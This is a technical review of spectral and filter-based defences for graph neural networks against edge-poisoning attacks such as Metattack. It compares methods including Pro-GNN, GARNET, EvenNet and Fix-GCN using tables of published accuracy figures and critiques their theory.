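GCN-SVD hardly helps against Metattack on the citation graphs. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Cora, its accuracy falls from 80.6% on the clean graph to 52.1% at a 25% budget, less than five points above an undefended GCN. At 20%, the defended model is slightly worse than the undefended one, and on Citeseer it is more than three points worse, even though the rank could be chosen from seven values between 5 and 200. A likely reason is that Metattack can add more than a thousand edges, many of which share endpoints, whereas Nettack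 adds a few at one node. Metattack's edges can together form patterns as strong as those in the original graph.

### Pro-GNN: learning the graph and the model together

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, object that a graph cleaned before training may not be the best one for the classifier. Their method, Pro-GNN, learns both at once. Let A′ be the attacked graph and B the learned one, a symmetric matrix whose entries lie between 0 and 1. Pro-GNN looks for the B and the weights θ that minimise

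$$\ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(B,X),y\big) + c_1\lVert B-A'\rVert_F^2 + c_2\lVert B\rVert_1 + c_3\lVert B\rVert_* + c_4\sum_{i<j}B_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2$$

where c₁ to c₄ are constants that the defender chooses.

The training loss favours graphs on which the classifier does well. The c₁ term is the total squared difference between B and the attacked graph A′. It keeps B close to A′, which is desirable because most edges in A′ are still real. The c₂ term is the sum of the entries of B, and it pushes weak edges to zero. The c₃ term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, and it makes B nearly low-rank. The last term penalises edges between nodes with different features, where xᵢ is the feature vector of node i and the degrees are those of the learned graph.

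In the published code, as Mujkanovic and colleagues describe it, an update of B has four steps:

1. Take a gradient step on the training loss, the closeness term and the feature term.
2. Compute the SVD, subtract a constant from every singular value, and set any negative results to zero.
3. Move every entry towards zero by another constant.
4. Force all entries into the range from 0 to 1.

Between updates, the GCN trains on the current B.

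Jin and colleagues justify the low-rank term by showing that Metattack quickly raises the rank of the adjacency matrix, and that removing false edges lowers the rank faster than removing real ones. But rank mostly reflects how irregularly the nodes are connected. If two papers share their only neighbour, adding an edge to one of them will usually remove a zero eigenvalue and raise the rank, whatever the new neighbour's class.

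In the joined triangles, the low-rank step of subtracting 1 from each singular value makes the false edge the strongest in the graph, with a weight of 0.56, compared with 0.46 for edge 1–3 and 0.28 for edge 1–2. The feature term works much better. If the features are +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a unit of weight on the false edge adds 1.33 to this term, while a unit on any real edge adds less than 0.02.

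Results on Cora also suggest that much of Pro-GNN's robustness comes from the features. The variant Pro-GNN-fs omits the feature term. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (Alchihabi, En and Guo, 2023) reports results for Pro-GNN and Pro-GNN-fs under Metattack, alongside its own method, ELR-GNN.

| Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 65.1% | 59.5% | 47.5% |
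| GCN-SVD | 80.6% | 78.3% | 71.4% | 66.6% | 58.9% | 52.0% |
| Pro-GNN-fs | 83.4% | 82.7% | 77.9% | 76.0% | 68.7% | 56.5% |
| Pro-GNN | 82.9% | 82.2% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 73.3% | 69.7% |
| ELR-GNN | 80.7% | 80.5% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |

At attack budgets up to 15%, Pro-GNN is about equally accurate with and without the feature term, so the other terms are enough in that range. At 25%, the feature term adds 13 percentage points of accuracy. Without it, Pro-GNN is only slightly more accurate than Kipf and Welling's MLP, which ignores the graph.

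Huang and colleagues report that Pro-GNN falls from 83.4% to 69.7% on Cora, but they took the better of two variants at each budget. The 83.4% belongs to the variant without the feature term, which ends at 56.5%, and the 69.7% belongs to the variant with it, which starts at 82.9%. Alchihabi and colleagues took their figures for GCN, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN from Jin and colleagues, and nearly all of Huang and colleagues' figures for these models on Cora are the same apart from rounding, so the two papers' tables are not independent.

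### ELR-GNN and GARNET

Pro-GNN is extremely slow, because it optimises a full n × n matrix and decomposes it again and again. ELR-GNN avoids most of this work. It computes the d largest singular values of the attacked graph once, puts them in a diagonal matrix Σ and keeps them fixed. During training it adjusts only the matrix U of singular vectors, which has d columns, and builds the graph as

$$B = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = U\,\Sigma^{1/2}$$

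It then deletes edges whose weight is below a threshold and normalises the result. The loss combines the classification error, the squared difference from the attacked graph and a penalty on the size of Λ. Training alternates between updating the GCN's weights and updating U.

Alchihabi and colleagues state that the left and right singular vectors of a symmetric matrix are equal. This is true only if no eigenvalue is negative. For a negative eigenvalue, the two vectors have opposite signs, and ΛΛᵀ turns the eigenvalue positive. With three components of the joined triangles, ELR-GNN would therefore start from a graph in which the false edge has a negative weight, so the threshold would delete it. But four new edges between the classes (1–4, 2–4, 3–5 and 3–6) would each have a weight of 0.43, the same as the real edge 1–3. Training can correct this, but ELR-GNN would not start from the truncated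 graph as intended.

ELR-GNN nevertheless performs well in experiments. At a 25% attack budget, it reaches 76.7% accuracy on Cora, seven points above Pro-GNN, and 73.2% on Citeseer, where its clean accuracy is 73.4%. On Polblogs, where it has no node features to use, its accuracy falls from 95.9% to 76.7%, compared with 49.2% for an attacked GCN. Its clean accuracy is also good except on Cora, where it is almost three points below that of the undefended GCN.

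Removing parts of the method shows how much it depends on staying near the observed graph. On Polblogs at a 25% budget, accuracy was 52.2% without the closeness term and 50.2% when U started from random values. Removing the threshold made little difference, with accuracy at 75.9%. At a 5% budget, every version except the one with the random start scored above 93%, so the simple truncated start is enough against a weak attack on this graph.

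Deng and colleagues' method, GARNET, discards all the edges of the attacked graph and builds a new one. It takes the r smallest eigenvalues λ of the normalised Laplacian (r is about 50) and gives each node r coordinates, which are its entries in the corresponding eigenvectors multiplied by √|1 − λ|. Unlike GCN-SVD, this selects only low frequencies. GARNET joins each node to its nearest neighbours in these coordinates, often about 50 of them. It then deletes new edges that add little, keeping those whose endpoints are close in these coordinates but would be poorly connected in the new graph without them. An ordinary GNN then trains on the remaining graph. A false edge can survive only if its endpoints are close in the low-frequency coordinates.

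Deng and colleagues support the nearest-neighbour step with a theorem that limits the total squared distance between linked nodes to 0.25r, but the theorem is false as printed. If one node is linked to nine others and r = 1, the single coordinate is about 0.71 for the central node and 0.24 for each of the others, so the nine squared distances add up to 2, eight times the limit. The limit holds if each node's coordinates are first divided by the square root of its degree. Without that step, a node with many neighbours can lie far from all of them, and the new graph may lose those edges.

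Deng and colleagues poisoned two citation graphs using Metattack with a 20% budget and tested several defences with a GCN as the classifier.

| Defence | Cora, clean → attacked | Pubmed, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% → 56.3% | 87.2% → 77.2% |
| GCN-SVD | 73.9% → 62.4% | 84.5% → 84.3% |
| Pro-GNN | 78.6% → 72.3% | 84.6% → 83.9% |
| GCN-LFR | 77.2% → 65.4% | 81.9% → 78.3% |
| GARNET | 79.6% → 73.9% | 85.4% → 85.1% |

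Every defence helps under attack but reduces accuracy on the clean graph. The loss ranges from under two points for GARNET to more than seven for GCN-SVD on Cora. GCN-SVD scores far better on Pubmed than on Cora, but edges matter less on Pubmed, so a defence can discard most of the information in them and still score well.

GARNET lowers clean accuracy on Cora by only 0.4 points when the classifier is GPRGNN, a model that learns the shape of its own filter. With both, accuracy falls only from 82.7% to 81.3% under attack. GPRGNN without GARNET still reaches 74.3% under attack, so the choice of classifier matters about as much as the defence.

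### GCN-LFR: low frequencies as a training aid

Chang and colleagues leave the attacked graph as it is and change the training. Their method, GCN-LFR, trains a second network next to the GCN. The second network uses the same weights W, but its layers average only over low frequencies:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(U_{\text{low}}\,F\,U_{\text{low}}^{\top}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

U_low contains the k lowest-frequency eigenvectors of the attacked graph, and F is a diagonal matrix with one learned number for each eigenvector. Chang and colleagues intend these numbers to select their "robust interval". Each round of training uses either the GCN's loss or the second network's, chosen at random. This was on average 1.74 times as fast as training on both losses together.

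After training, GCN-LFR drops the second network and predicts with the ordinary GCN, so false edges still distort the averages it takes over neighbours at test time. The method can only improve the weights, which helps against poisoning but doesn't remove this distortion.

Under Metattack on Cora, GCN-LFR scored 77.7%, compared with 70.1% for an undefended GCN, 71.7% for GCN-SVD and 77.3% for Pro-GNN. However, a second table in the same paper, comparing versions of the method, gives different results for the same models and graphs. The two additional graphs are Coauthor CS, which links researchers who have co-written papers, and Amazon Photo, which links products that customers often buy together.

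| Graph | Main comparison, GCN → GCN-LFR | Comparison of versions, GCN → GCN-LFR |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.1% → 77.7% | 77.1% → 79.1% |
| Citeseer | 65.7% → 69.0% | 65.4% → 67.0% |
| Pubmed | 80.7% → 85.5% | 79.4% → 80.2% |
| Coauthor CS | 83.6% → 87.5% | 81.6% → 83.7% |
| Amazon Photo | 85.4% → 88.7% | 82.4% → 94.3% |

All these figures are accuracies on attacked graphs. The two tables show gains of 7.6 and 2.0 points on Cora, and 4.8 and 0.8 on Pubmed. The last figure for Amazon Photo is implausible, because GCN-LFR's accuracy on the clean graph is 92.8% in the same table. It may be a misprint for 84.3%, which would make the gain similar to the other four. In Deng and colleagues' test, GCN-LFR gained nine points on Cora but only one on Pubmed, and scored well below Pro-GNN on both.

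Chang and colleagues also claim that GCN-LFR does no harm when there is no attack, which is roughly right for a plain GCN in their own tests but wrong in general. They tried five models on five clean graphs, and accuracy fell in 16 of the 25 cases, with an average loss of 0.9 points over all 25. The plain GCN's accuracy changed little, apart from a two-point loss on Citeseer. The largest loss was on Coauthor CS, where JK-Net, a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers, fell from 92.7% to 89.1%. Four of the five models lost between 1.9 and 3.6 points on that graph. With a GCN, Deng and colleagues measured losses of about four points on the clean Cora graph and five on clean Pubmed.

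A version of GCN-LFR with a fixed filter replaces F with the eigenvalues themselves. It still trains together with the GCN, but it reached only 77.9% accuracy on clean Cora, about five points below the GCN's 83.0%, and under attack it was less accurate than the undefended GCN on all five graphs. Low frequencies therefore do not protect the model by themselves, and any benefit depends on the learned numbers in F. Nothing forces these numbers to form a smooth low-pass filter, so some of GCN-LFR's gain may come from the extra training signal that a second view of the graph provides. Repeating the experiment with eigenvectors from another part of the spectrum would help to test this.

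### Graphs that are not low-rank or homophilous

A low-rank method works only if a few components capture the graph's useful structure. A graph made up of separate pairs of linked nodes is the opposite extreme. Its singular values are all 1, so they give no basis for keeping one pair over another, and dropping half of the components removes half of the structure.

Huang and colleagues blame this sort of mismatch for Pro-GNN's poor results on Github, which is dense and has a high rank. But Pro-GNN scores about 73% there at every attack budget, the same as the undefended GCN, which probably made little use of the edges even without an attack. The Github results are therefore weak evidence for or against the low-rank assumption.

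The evidence is clearer on heterophilous graphs. Deng and colleagues tested the defences on Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of linked Wikipedia pages, with GPRGNN as the classifier and the same 20% Metattack budget.

| Defence | Chameleon, clean → attacked | Squirrel, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% → 53.2% | 39.5% → 35.2% |
| GCN-SVD | 47.3% → 45.1% | 31.4% → 23.9% |
| Pro-GNN | 48.4% → 46.7% | 31.6% → 29.4% |
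| GARNET | 61.1% → 60.0% | 43.4% → 42.0% |

On both graphs, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN are less accurate without an attack than the undefended model is under attack. Pro-GNN loses accuracy because its feature term removes edges between dissimilar nodes, and on a heterophilous graph many of those edges are real and informative.

GCN-SVD has no such term, and it should be able to preserve some heterophilous structure because it keeps strongly negative eigenvalues. Deng and colleagues attribute its failure to the negative edge weights that truncation creates, which interfere with how GPRGNN learns its filter. The loss of all the weaker components probably contributes too.

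GARNET's good results are more surprising, because it uses only low frequencies. It assumes that linked nodes have similar coordinates and does not require neighbours to share a class. But on clean Squirrel it also beats the undefended model by four points, so its new graph seems to add something that the original edges lack. This may come from the node features, which GARNET can include when it searches for nearest neighbours.

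### Computing cost

Alchihabi and colleagues timed three of the defences on the same graphics card, with 1,000 rounds of training each.

| Graph | GCN-SVD | ELR-GNN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 65 s | 119 s | 67,050 s |
| Citeseer | 62 s | 89 s | 43,895 s |
| Polblogs | 22 s | 52 s | 7,602 s |

Pro-GNN took more than 18 hours even on Cora, a small graph. GCN-SVD and ELR-GNN compute one truncated decomposition before training, while Pro-GNN computes a new one at every update.

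Memory is the other obstacle. Truncation makes the graph dense by giving nearly every pair of nodes a small weight. Pubmed's original adjacency matrix has about 389 million entries, of which only about 89,000 are non-zero. Deng and colleagues ran out of memory on Pubmed when they combined GPRGNN with GCN-SVD or Pro-GNN. ELR-GNN deletes weak edges, but multiplying out ΛΛᵀ in full still produces all n² entries first. Alchihabi and colleagues did not test it on any graph larger than Cora.

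GCN-LFR adds no computation at test time. The computation needed to prepare it grows with the square of the number of nodes if k is a fixed share of them, as it was in Chang and colleagues' experiments. GARNET's running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the graph, and was 40 minutes on the arXiv graph and four hours on Products. Under GR-BCD with a 25% budget, its accuracy was 61.3% on arXiv and 75.0% on Products, compared with 45.2% and 64.7% for an undefended GCN. Without an attack, the two models' accuracies were within a point of each other on both graphs.

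All these results come from attacks that don't account for the defence. Entezari and colleagues had already built LowBlow, an attack on the top components, and Mujkanovic and colleagues later designed attacks against GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN.

### Pruning edges by a spectral score

A method from December 2025 uses eigenvectors to decide which edges to delete. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, first trains a GNN and takes the numbers in its hidden layer as coordinates for the nodes. The method then builds a second graph that joins each node to its nearest neighbours in these coordinates. With L_X for the Laplacian of the original graph and L_Y for that of the second one, it looks for signals v that make the following ratio large:

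$$\frac{v^{\top} L_X\, v}{v^{\top} L_Y\, v}$$

Such signals vary a lot along the original edges but little between nodes that the GNN represents similarly. An edge gets a high score if these signals differ strongly between its endpoints, and Wang deletes the 20% of edges with the highest scores.

Wang tested this on Citeseer with a two-layer GCN and an evasion attack. For each correctly classified test node, the attack adds an edge to the most similar node of another class, until the budget runs out.

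| Added edges | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| About 15% (the most possible) | 66.2% | 66.3% |

Wang concludes that pruning improves robustness, because the attack barely changes accuracy on the pruned graph. But pruning itself lowers accuracy by 2.2 points before any attack, exactly as much as the strongest version of the attack does without pruning. The pruned model is less accurate at every smaller attack budget and only 0.1 points more accurate at the largest, a difference of one paper in the usual test set of 1,000. Both columns also report the best test accuracy reached during training, so a difference this small is not meaningful.

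The experiment could not show that the score detects false edges, because Wang pruned the clean graph and added the false edges afterwards. Wang also chose those edges using the unpruned model, which gives the pruned model an advantage. A fairer test would poison the graph first, prune it, and then count how many of the deleted edges were false.

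## Mid-pass, even-order and adjustable filters

A defender can leave the false edges in place and choose a filter that they distort less. This needs no decomposition or second graph, so it takes little more computation than an ordinary GCN.

The filters in this section are nearly all polynomials in the normalised adjacency Â. Write μ for an eigenvalue of Â, so that μ = 1 is the lowest frequency, μ = 0 is the middle and μ = −1 is the highest. The general form is the one GPRGNN uses:

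$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k\,\hat{A}^k\,t(X)$$

Here t is a small MLP applied to the features, and Âᵏ collects information along walks of k edges. GPRGNN learns the coefficients w₀ to w_K together with the other weights, so the training data determine whether its filter is low-pass, high-pass or something else. It was not designed as a defence. Mid-GCN and EvenNet both restrict the coefficients, which is meant to make the model more robust.

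### What Mid-GCN's filter passes

Huang and colleagues built Mid-GCN on their claim that attacks move the middle eigenvalues least. One layer computes

$$(\alpha I - \hat{A})(I + \hat{A})\,XW = \big(\alpha I - (1-\alpha)\hat{A} - \hat{A}^2\big)XW$$

where α is a number between 0 and 2 that the defender chooses. At α = 1 the filter is I − Â², which has no one-hop term. Huang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because changing a node's direct neighbours does more harm than changing distant ones, and because a node has many more neighbours at two hops than at one.

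They describe the filter as high-pass when α is near 0 and low-pass when α is near 2. The filter multiplies each component by a gain of (α − μ)(1 + μ).

| α | Lowest frequency (μ = 1) | Middle (μ = 0) | Highest frequency (μ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The factor I + Â removes the highest frequency for every α. At α = 0, the lowest frequency has by far the largest gain in magnitude. This gain is negative, but the learned weights W can reverse its sign. A small α therefore does not give a high-pass filter.

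The largest gain away from the lowest frequency is ((1 + α)/2)², at μ = (α − 1)/2. The gain at the lowest frequency, μ = 1, is larger than this whenever α is below about 0.66. Huang and colleagues used values below 0.66 for five graphs: 0.5 for Cora, 0.55 for Citeseer and Github, and 0.2 for Polblogs and Cora-ML. For the heterophilous graph Film they used 2, which gives a broad low-pass filter. None of the six models is a mid-pass filter in the sense of the table's third row, and all six have a one-hop term.

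In the two-triangle graph from the earlier examples, the class signal has μ = 1 and the noise has μ = −0.5. The mid-pass filter I − Â² removes the class signal and keeps three quarters of the noise. At α = 0.5, the setting for Cora, the gains are −1 for the class signal and 0.5 for the noise, so the output is the ordinary neighbour average with its sign reversed.

In tests with a 10% Metattack budget on Cora and Citeseer, accuracy stayed stable for α between 0 and 0.7. Huang and colleagues concluded that middle and high frequencies are critical for the defence, but the result at α = 0 undermines this explanation. The filter blocks μ = 0 completely at that setting, so accuracy should have dropped if the middle frequencies were protecting the model.

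At α = 0.5, however, Mid-GCN has a gain of 0 at μ = 0.5, so a class component that an attack has pushed down to μ = 0.6 gets a gain of only −0.16. Calling it a low-pass filter would therefore be too simple. Mid-GCN may well be robust, but its position in the spectrum does not explain why.

### Mid-GCN and GPRGNN under Metattack

Huang and colleagues compared Mid-GCN with a normally trained GPRGNN on Cora. They ran Metattack on a surrogate, with its default settings.

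| Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPRGNN | 85.4% | 81.9% | 76.4% | 72.5% | 61.8% | 57.2% |
| Mid-GCN | 84.6% | 82.9% | 80.1% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 72.9% |

GPRGNN is slightly better than Mid-GCN on the clean graph but almost 16 points worse at the largest attack budget. A plausible reason is that GPRGNN's free coefficients can adapt to the corrupted neighbourhoods in the training data, while Mid-GCN has only one number to set.

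On Citeseer, Mid-GCN's accuracy falls from 74.2% to 69.1% at a 25% budget. The latter is only 0.2 points above Pro-GNN, whose accuracy varied by 2.8 points between runs. On Polblogs, Mid-GCN falls from 95.8% to 64.7%, well below the 76.7% that Alchihabi and colleagues reported for ELR-GNN. On Github, Mid-GCN, with its fixed filter, and GPRGNN, with its learned one, both stay near 80% at every budget.

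The low figures for GPRGNN on Cora are also doubtful. At a 20% budget, GPRGNN scored 61.8% in Huang's tests, but Lei, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured 76.3% in *EvenNet*, and Deng and colleagues measured 74.3%. The undefended GCN scored 63.8% in *EvenNet* and 59.6% in Huang's tests, so a weaker attack accounts for only part of the difference. Lei and colleagues also tried several starting values for GPRGNN's coefficients, including some that give a node's own features most of the weight, which may explain more of the difference. With the *EvenNet* figure, GPRGNN would be level with Mid-GCN at 20%.

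### EvenNet and the neighbours of neighbours

Lei and colleagues start from GPRGNN and remove all the odd powers of Â:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor K/2\rfloor} w_k\,\hat{A}^{2k}\,t(X)$$

The idea comes from balance theory, which sociologists use to describe networks of friends and enemies. A friend of a friend is probably a friend, and so is an enemy of an enemy. A node two steps away is therefore probably a friend, whether the edges stand for friendship or hostility.

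To put this in numbers, suppose a graph has C classes of equal size. A share h of the edges join nodes of the same class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. Take k random steps from some node, and suppose that each step depends only on the class of the current node. The probability of ending in the starting class, minus the probability of ending in any one other class, is

$$r^k, \qquad r = h - \frac{1-h}{C-1}$$

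A positive value means that nodes k steps away are evidence for a node's own class. With two classes, r is 2h − 1.

| Share of same-class edges, h | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | 0.64 |

If h falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the evidence from direct neighbours reverses, and a model that learned to trust them will be wrong most of the time. The evidence from two steps away is the same at both values. For even k, rᵏ can never be negative. Lei and colleagues turn this into a theorem by treating h as equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With two classes, odd steps then tell a model nothing on average, while even steps still help. (Their recursion for longer walks treats the earlier steps as independent of h, which gives 5/9 instead of 3/5 for the average same-class probability after four steps, but the conclusion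 holds.)

The argument applies only when homophily reverses, but poisoning attacks on citation graphs make it decline. When h falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the one-step evidence loses half its strength and the two-step evidence loses three quarters. With Cora's seven classes, r turns negative only if h drops below 1/7. After Metattack with a 20% budget, Lei and colleagues measured an h of 0.42 even around the training nodes.

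EvenNet could still help in another way. Because attacks concentrate on the training nodes, a model learns its filter on a badly damaged part of the graph and applies it to a less damaged part. Lei and colleagues measured the share of same-class pairs in both parts of Cora.

| Attack on Cora, 20% budget | Distance | Training part | Test part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 1 hop | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
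| Metattack | 2 hops | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Min-max | 1 hop | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Min-max | 2 hops | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

Under Metattack, the gap at two hops is less than half the gap at one hop. Under Xu and colleagues' min-max attack, the two-hop gap is only slightly smaller than the one-hop gap. The random-step model predicts a two-hop share of about 0.23 in the training part, which is lower than the share observed under Metattack. The observed share may be higher because Metattack attaches several papers from one class to the same paper from another, which makes those papers two-hop neighbours of each other. An attacker who knew that the defender used only even powers would have no reason to leave this pattern.

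### EvenNet's results

Lei and colleagues tested EvenNet against both poisoning attacks with a 20% budget. They computed the attacks on a two-layer GCN, not on EvenNet. ACM is a graph of 3,025 papers in three classes.

| Model | Metattack: Cora | Citeseer | ACM | Min-max: Cora | Citeseer | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 58.6% | 62.9% | 85.7% | 59.8% | 63.7% | 85.7% |
| GCN | 63.8% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 68.0% | 69.4% |
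| Pro-GNN | 75.3% | 68.2% | 84.0% | 77.9% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| GPRGNN | 76.3% | 69.6% | 88.8% | 77.2% | 72.8% | 88.2% |
| EvenNet | 77.7% | 71.0% | 89.8% | 78.4% | 73.5% | 89.8% |

EvenNet has the highest accuracy in every column, but it beats GPRGNN by only 0.7 to 1.6 points, and on Cora under Metattack GPRGNN's accuracy varied by 1.4 points between splits. GPRGNN, which keeps the odd powers, has most of the same advantage over the GCN. Both models have a separate MLP for the features, a term for each node's own features and a learned filter, and these seem to matter more than leaving out the odd powers.

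Restricting the filter to even powers makes a large difference when homophily reverses. On artificial graphs, Lei and colleagues trained models where 92% of edges joined nodes of the same class and tested them where only 8% did. GPRGNN's accuracy was 53.5%, little better than guessing between the two classes, while EvenNet's was 94.6%. Both had scored above 95% when the test graph resembled the training graph. A version that penalised the odd coefficients instead of removing them reached 93.9%.

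An evasion version of DICE comes close to this situation on a real graph. It rewires the test part of the graph and does not change the edges between labelled nodes.

| Changes on ACM, as a share of the edges | GPRGNN | EvenNet |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| 80% | 73.2% | 88.3% |
| 120% | 63.4% | 88.7% |

Few attackers could make more changes than the graph has edges, but EvenNet is ten points ahead when the changes equal 40% of the edges. However, the MLP scored 85.7% on this graph without using any edges, so a defender who ignored the graph would have scored only about three points lower than EvenNet.

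Random changes spread over the whole graph create no such gap between training and test, and EvenNet has no advantage against them. With random changes to 20% of Cora's edges, GPRGNN scored 82.6% and EvenNet 82.4%.

EvenNet is slightly but fairly consistently less accurate than GPRGNN on clean graphs. With 60% of the nodes used for training, it scored lower on seven of eight graphs, including Cora (by 1.1 points), Citeseer (1.5) and Squirrel (2.1). It scored 0.3 points higher on Texas, a small graph with 183 nodes.

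### Mid-pass or band-reject?

Lei and colleagues describe EvenNet as a band-reject filter, which keeps the low and high frequencies and suppresses the middle, whereas Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the middle and suppressing both ends. But the true mid-pass filter, I − Â², contains only even powers, so it also belongs to the EvenNet family. Even powers guarantee only that μ and −μ have the same gain. The coefficients that EvenNet learns determine whether the middle frequencies pass.

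Both groups support their filters with the same example, a ring of nodes that either all belong to one class or alternate between two. The class signal is the lowest frequency on the single-class ring and the highest on the alternating ring. Lei and colleagues show that a filter can do equally well on the two rings only if it has the same gain at both ends of the spectrum. Huang and colleagues point out that their mid-pass filter meets this condition. Its gains at the two ends are 2(α − 1) and 0, so they are equal only when α = 1. Both gains are then 0, and the filter does equally badly on the two rings because it deletes the class signal on both.

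### DCQ-GNN and the cancellation claim

*Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (Yan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same filter in DCQ-GNN, which it presents as a robust alternative to long polynomials. DCQ-GNN runs several quadratic filters in parallel, in low-pass, mid-pass and high-pass channels, along with an all-pass channel that leaves the features unchanged. A learned gate sets the mixture of channels for each node.

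For their theoretical argument about attacks, Yan and colleagues single out a concave filter, meaning one whose graph curves downwards:

$$2L - L^2 = L(2I - L) = (I - \hat{A})(I + \hat{A}) = I - \hat{A}^2$$

This is Mid-GCN's filter at α = 1. Yan and colleagues claim that it exactly cancels the effect of a false edge under certain conditions. They consider a target u that an attacker has joined to a node v. In a GCN without self-loops, v adds x_v/√(d_u d_v) to the output at u. In Â²x, the walks that go from u through v to v's neighbours add

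$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}} \sum_{t\,\in\,N(v)} \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{d_v d_t}}$$

If v's neighbours have nearly the same features and degrees as v, this is again approximately x_v/√(d_u d_v). The argument is that the two contributions cancel because the filter subtracts Â²x.

But the two contributions cannot cancel. The first belongs to the GCN and is absent from this filter's output, because I − Â² has no one-hop term. Only the second remains, with a minus sign, so the false edge has about the same effect as in the GCN but in the opposite direction.

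Suppose that every node has four neighbours, u and its class have the value +1, and v and its class have the value −1. If an attacker replaces one of u's real neighbours with v, the neighbour average at u falls from 1 to 0.5, and the output of I − Â² rises from 0 to 0.375. The second change is slightly smaller only because v now has u, whose value is +1, as a neighbour. The assumption that all of v's neighbours resemble v excludes this case, because u is one of those neighbours and differs from v. Taken literally, the assumption covers only false edges between similar nodes, which do little harm.

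The reversed sign may even help, since it pushes u away from v's class, but it also pushes u away from the classes of its real neighbours. When all of u's surroundings belong to its own class, the output is 0, so a classifier cannot use it to identify that class. The filter Â − Â² would actually produce the cancellation, and its gain μ(1 − μ) is 0 at the lowest frequency. It would cancel true neighbours along with false ones because the calculation does not distinguish them.

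A smaller inconsistency is that the proposition bounds the remaining error by ε√(d_u/d_v) but the proof gives ε/√(d_u d_v), where ε is the largest difference between v's features and those of its neighbours. Both bounds describe how far the two contributions differ in size and don't measure how much of the attack survives.

Yan and colleagues tested DCQ-GNN against DICE on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science. DICE uses no model, so the attack was not tailored to DCQ-GNN or to a surrogate. BernNet and JacobiConv also use learned polynomial filters.

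| Model | Clean | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.0% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 60.6% |
| JacobiConv | 83.1% | 80.2% | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| BernNet | 83.8% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 71.9% |
| DCQ-GNN | 85.5% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 77.6% |

DCQ-GNN loses 7.9 points at the largest budget, against 11.9 for BernNet and 21.4 for the GCN. Yan and colleagues take this to confirm the cancellation, but other parts of the model could produce the same result. On WikiCS the gate gives most weight to the low-pass and all-pass channels, and the all-pass channel is immune to structural attacks. On the clean graph, removing either the mid-pass or the high-pass channel lowers the score by about a point. Repeating these removals on the attacked graph would show which channel provides the robustness. The paper includes EvenNet, the model most similar to the concave filter, in its clean comparison but not in the DICE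 test.

### Fix-GCN

Khan, Ben Hamza and Youssef (2025), in *Fixed-Point Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, return to low frequencies. In terms of the Laplacian's eigenvalue λ, their filter is

$$h_s(\lambda) = \frac{1}{(1+s)\lambda - s\lambda^2}$$

with s between 0 and 1. Applying it directly would require inverting a large matrix. Khan and colleagues instead rewrite the problem as H = PH + X, with P = (1 − s)Â + sÂ², and solve it by repeatedly inserting the current H on the right-hand side. Each repetition becomes one layer of the network:

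$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\big((1-s)\hat{A} + s\hat{A}^2\big)H^{(l)}W^{(l)} + X\,\widetilde{W}^{(l)}\Big)$$

The last term is a residual connection, which feeds the original features into every layer with their own weights. Each layer multiplies by Â twice, compared with once in a GCN layer, so the amount of computation still grows in proportion to the number of edges.

The derivation does not hold at λ = 0, the lowest frequency, which every graph has, because the filter divides by zero there. P multiplies this component by exactly 1, so each repetition adds the same amount and the process never reaches a fixed point. Khan and colleagues prove that no eigenvalue of P exceeds 1 in magnitude, which rules out exponential growth but not this linear growth.

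In practice the gap matters little, because the network has only two layers and learns its own weights. The experiments use s = 0.2. If all the weights were 1 and there were no nonlinear functions, two layers with this value would form a mild low-pass filter that never removes a node's own features, with gains of 3 at the lowest frequency, 1 in the middle and 0.76 at the highest.

The name "flexible-pass" can also be misleading. For s above 1/3, h_s rises again towards the highest frequencies, so larger values do more than relax the filter. At s = 0.5, P is (Â + Â²)/2, which is Mid-GCN's filter at α = 0 apart from a constant factor. Huang and colleagues call that setting of Mid-GCN high-pass, while Khan and colleagues present P as part of a low-pass design.

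For global attacks, Khan and colleagues also ran Metattack on a surrogate. The table shows the accuracy they report on the clean graph and at a 25% budget.

| Graph | GCN | Mid-GCN | Fix-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.5% → 47.5% | 84.6% → 72.9% | 84.8% → 77.6% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% → 56.9% | 74.2% → 69.1% | 73.7% → 70.5% |
| Cora-ML | 85.9% → 48.8% | 86.6% → 67.2% | 86.8% → 76.1% |
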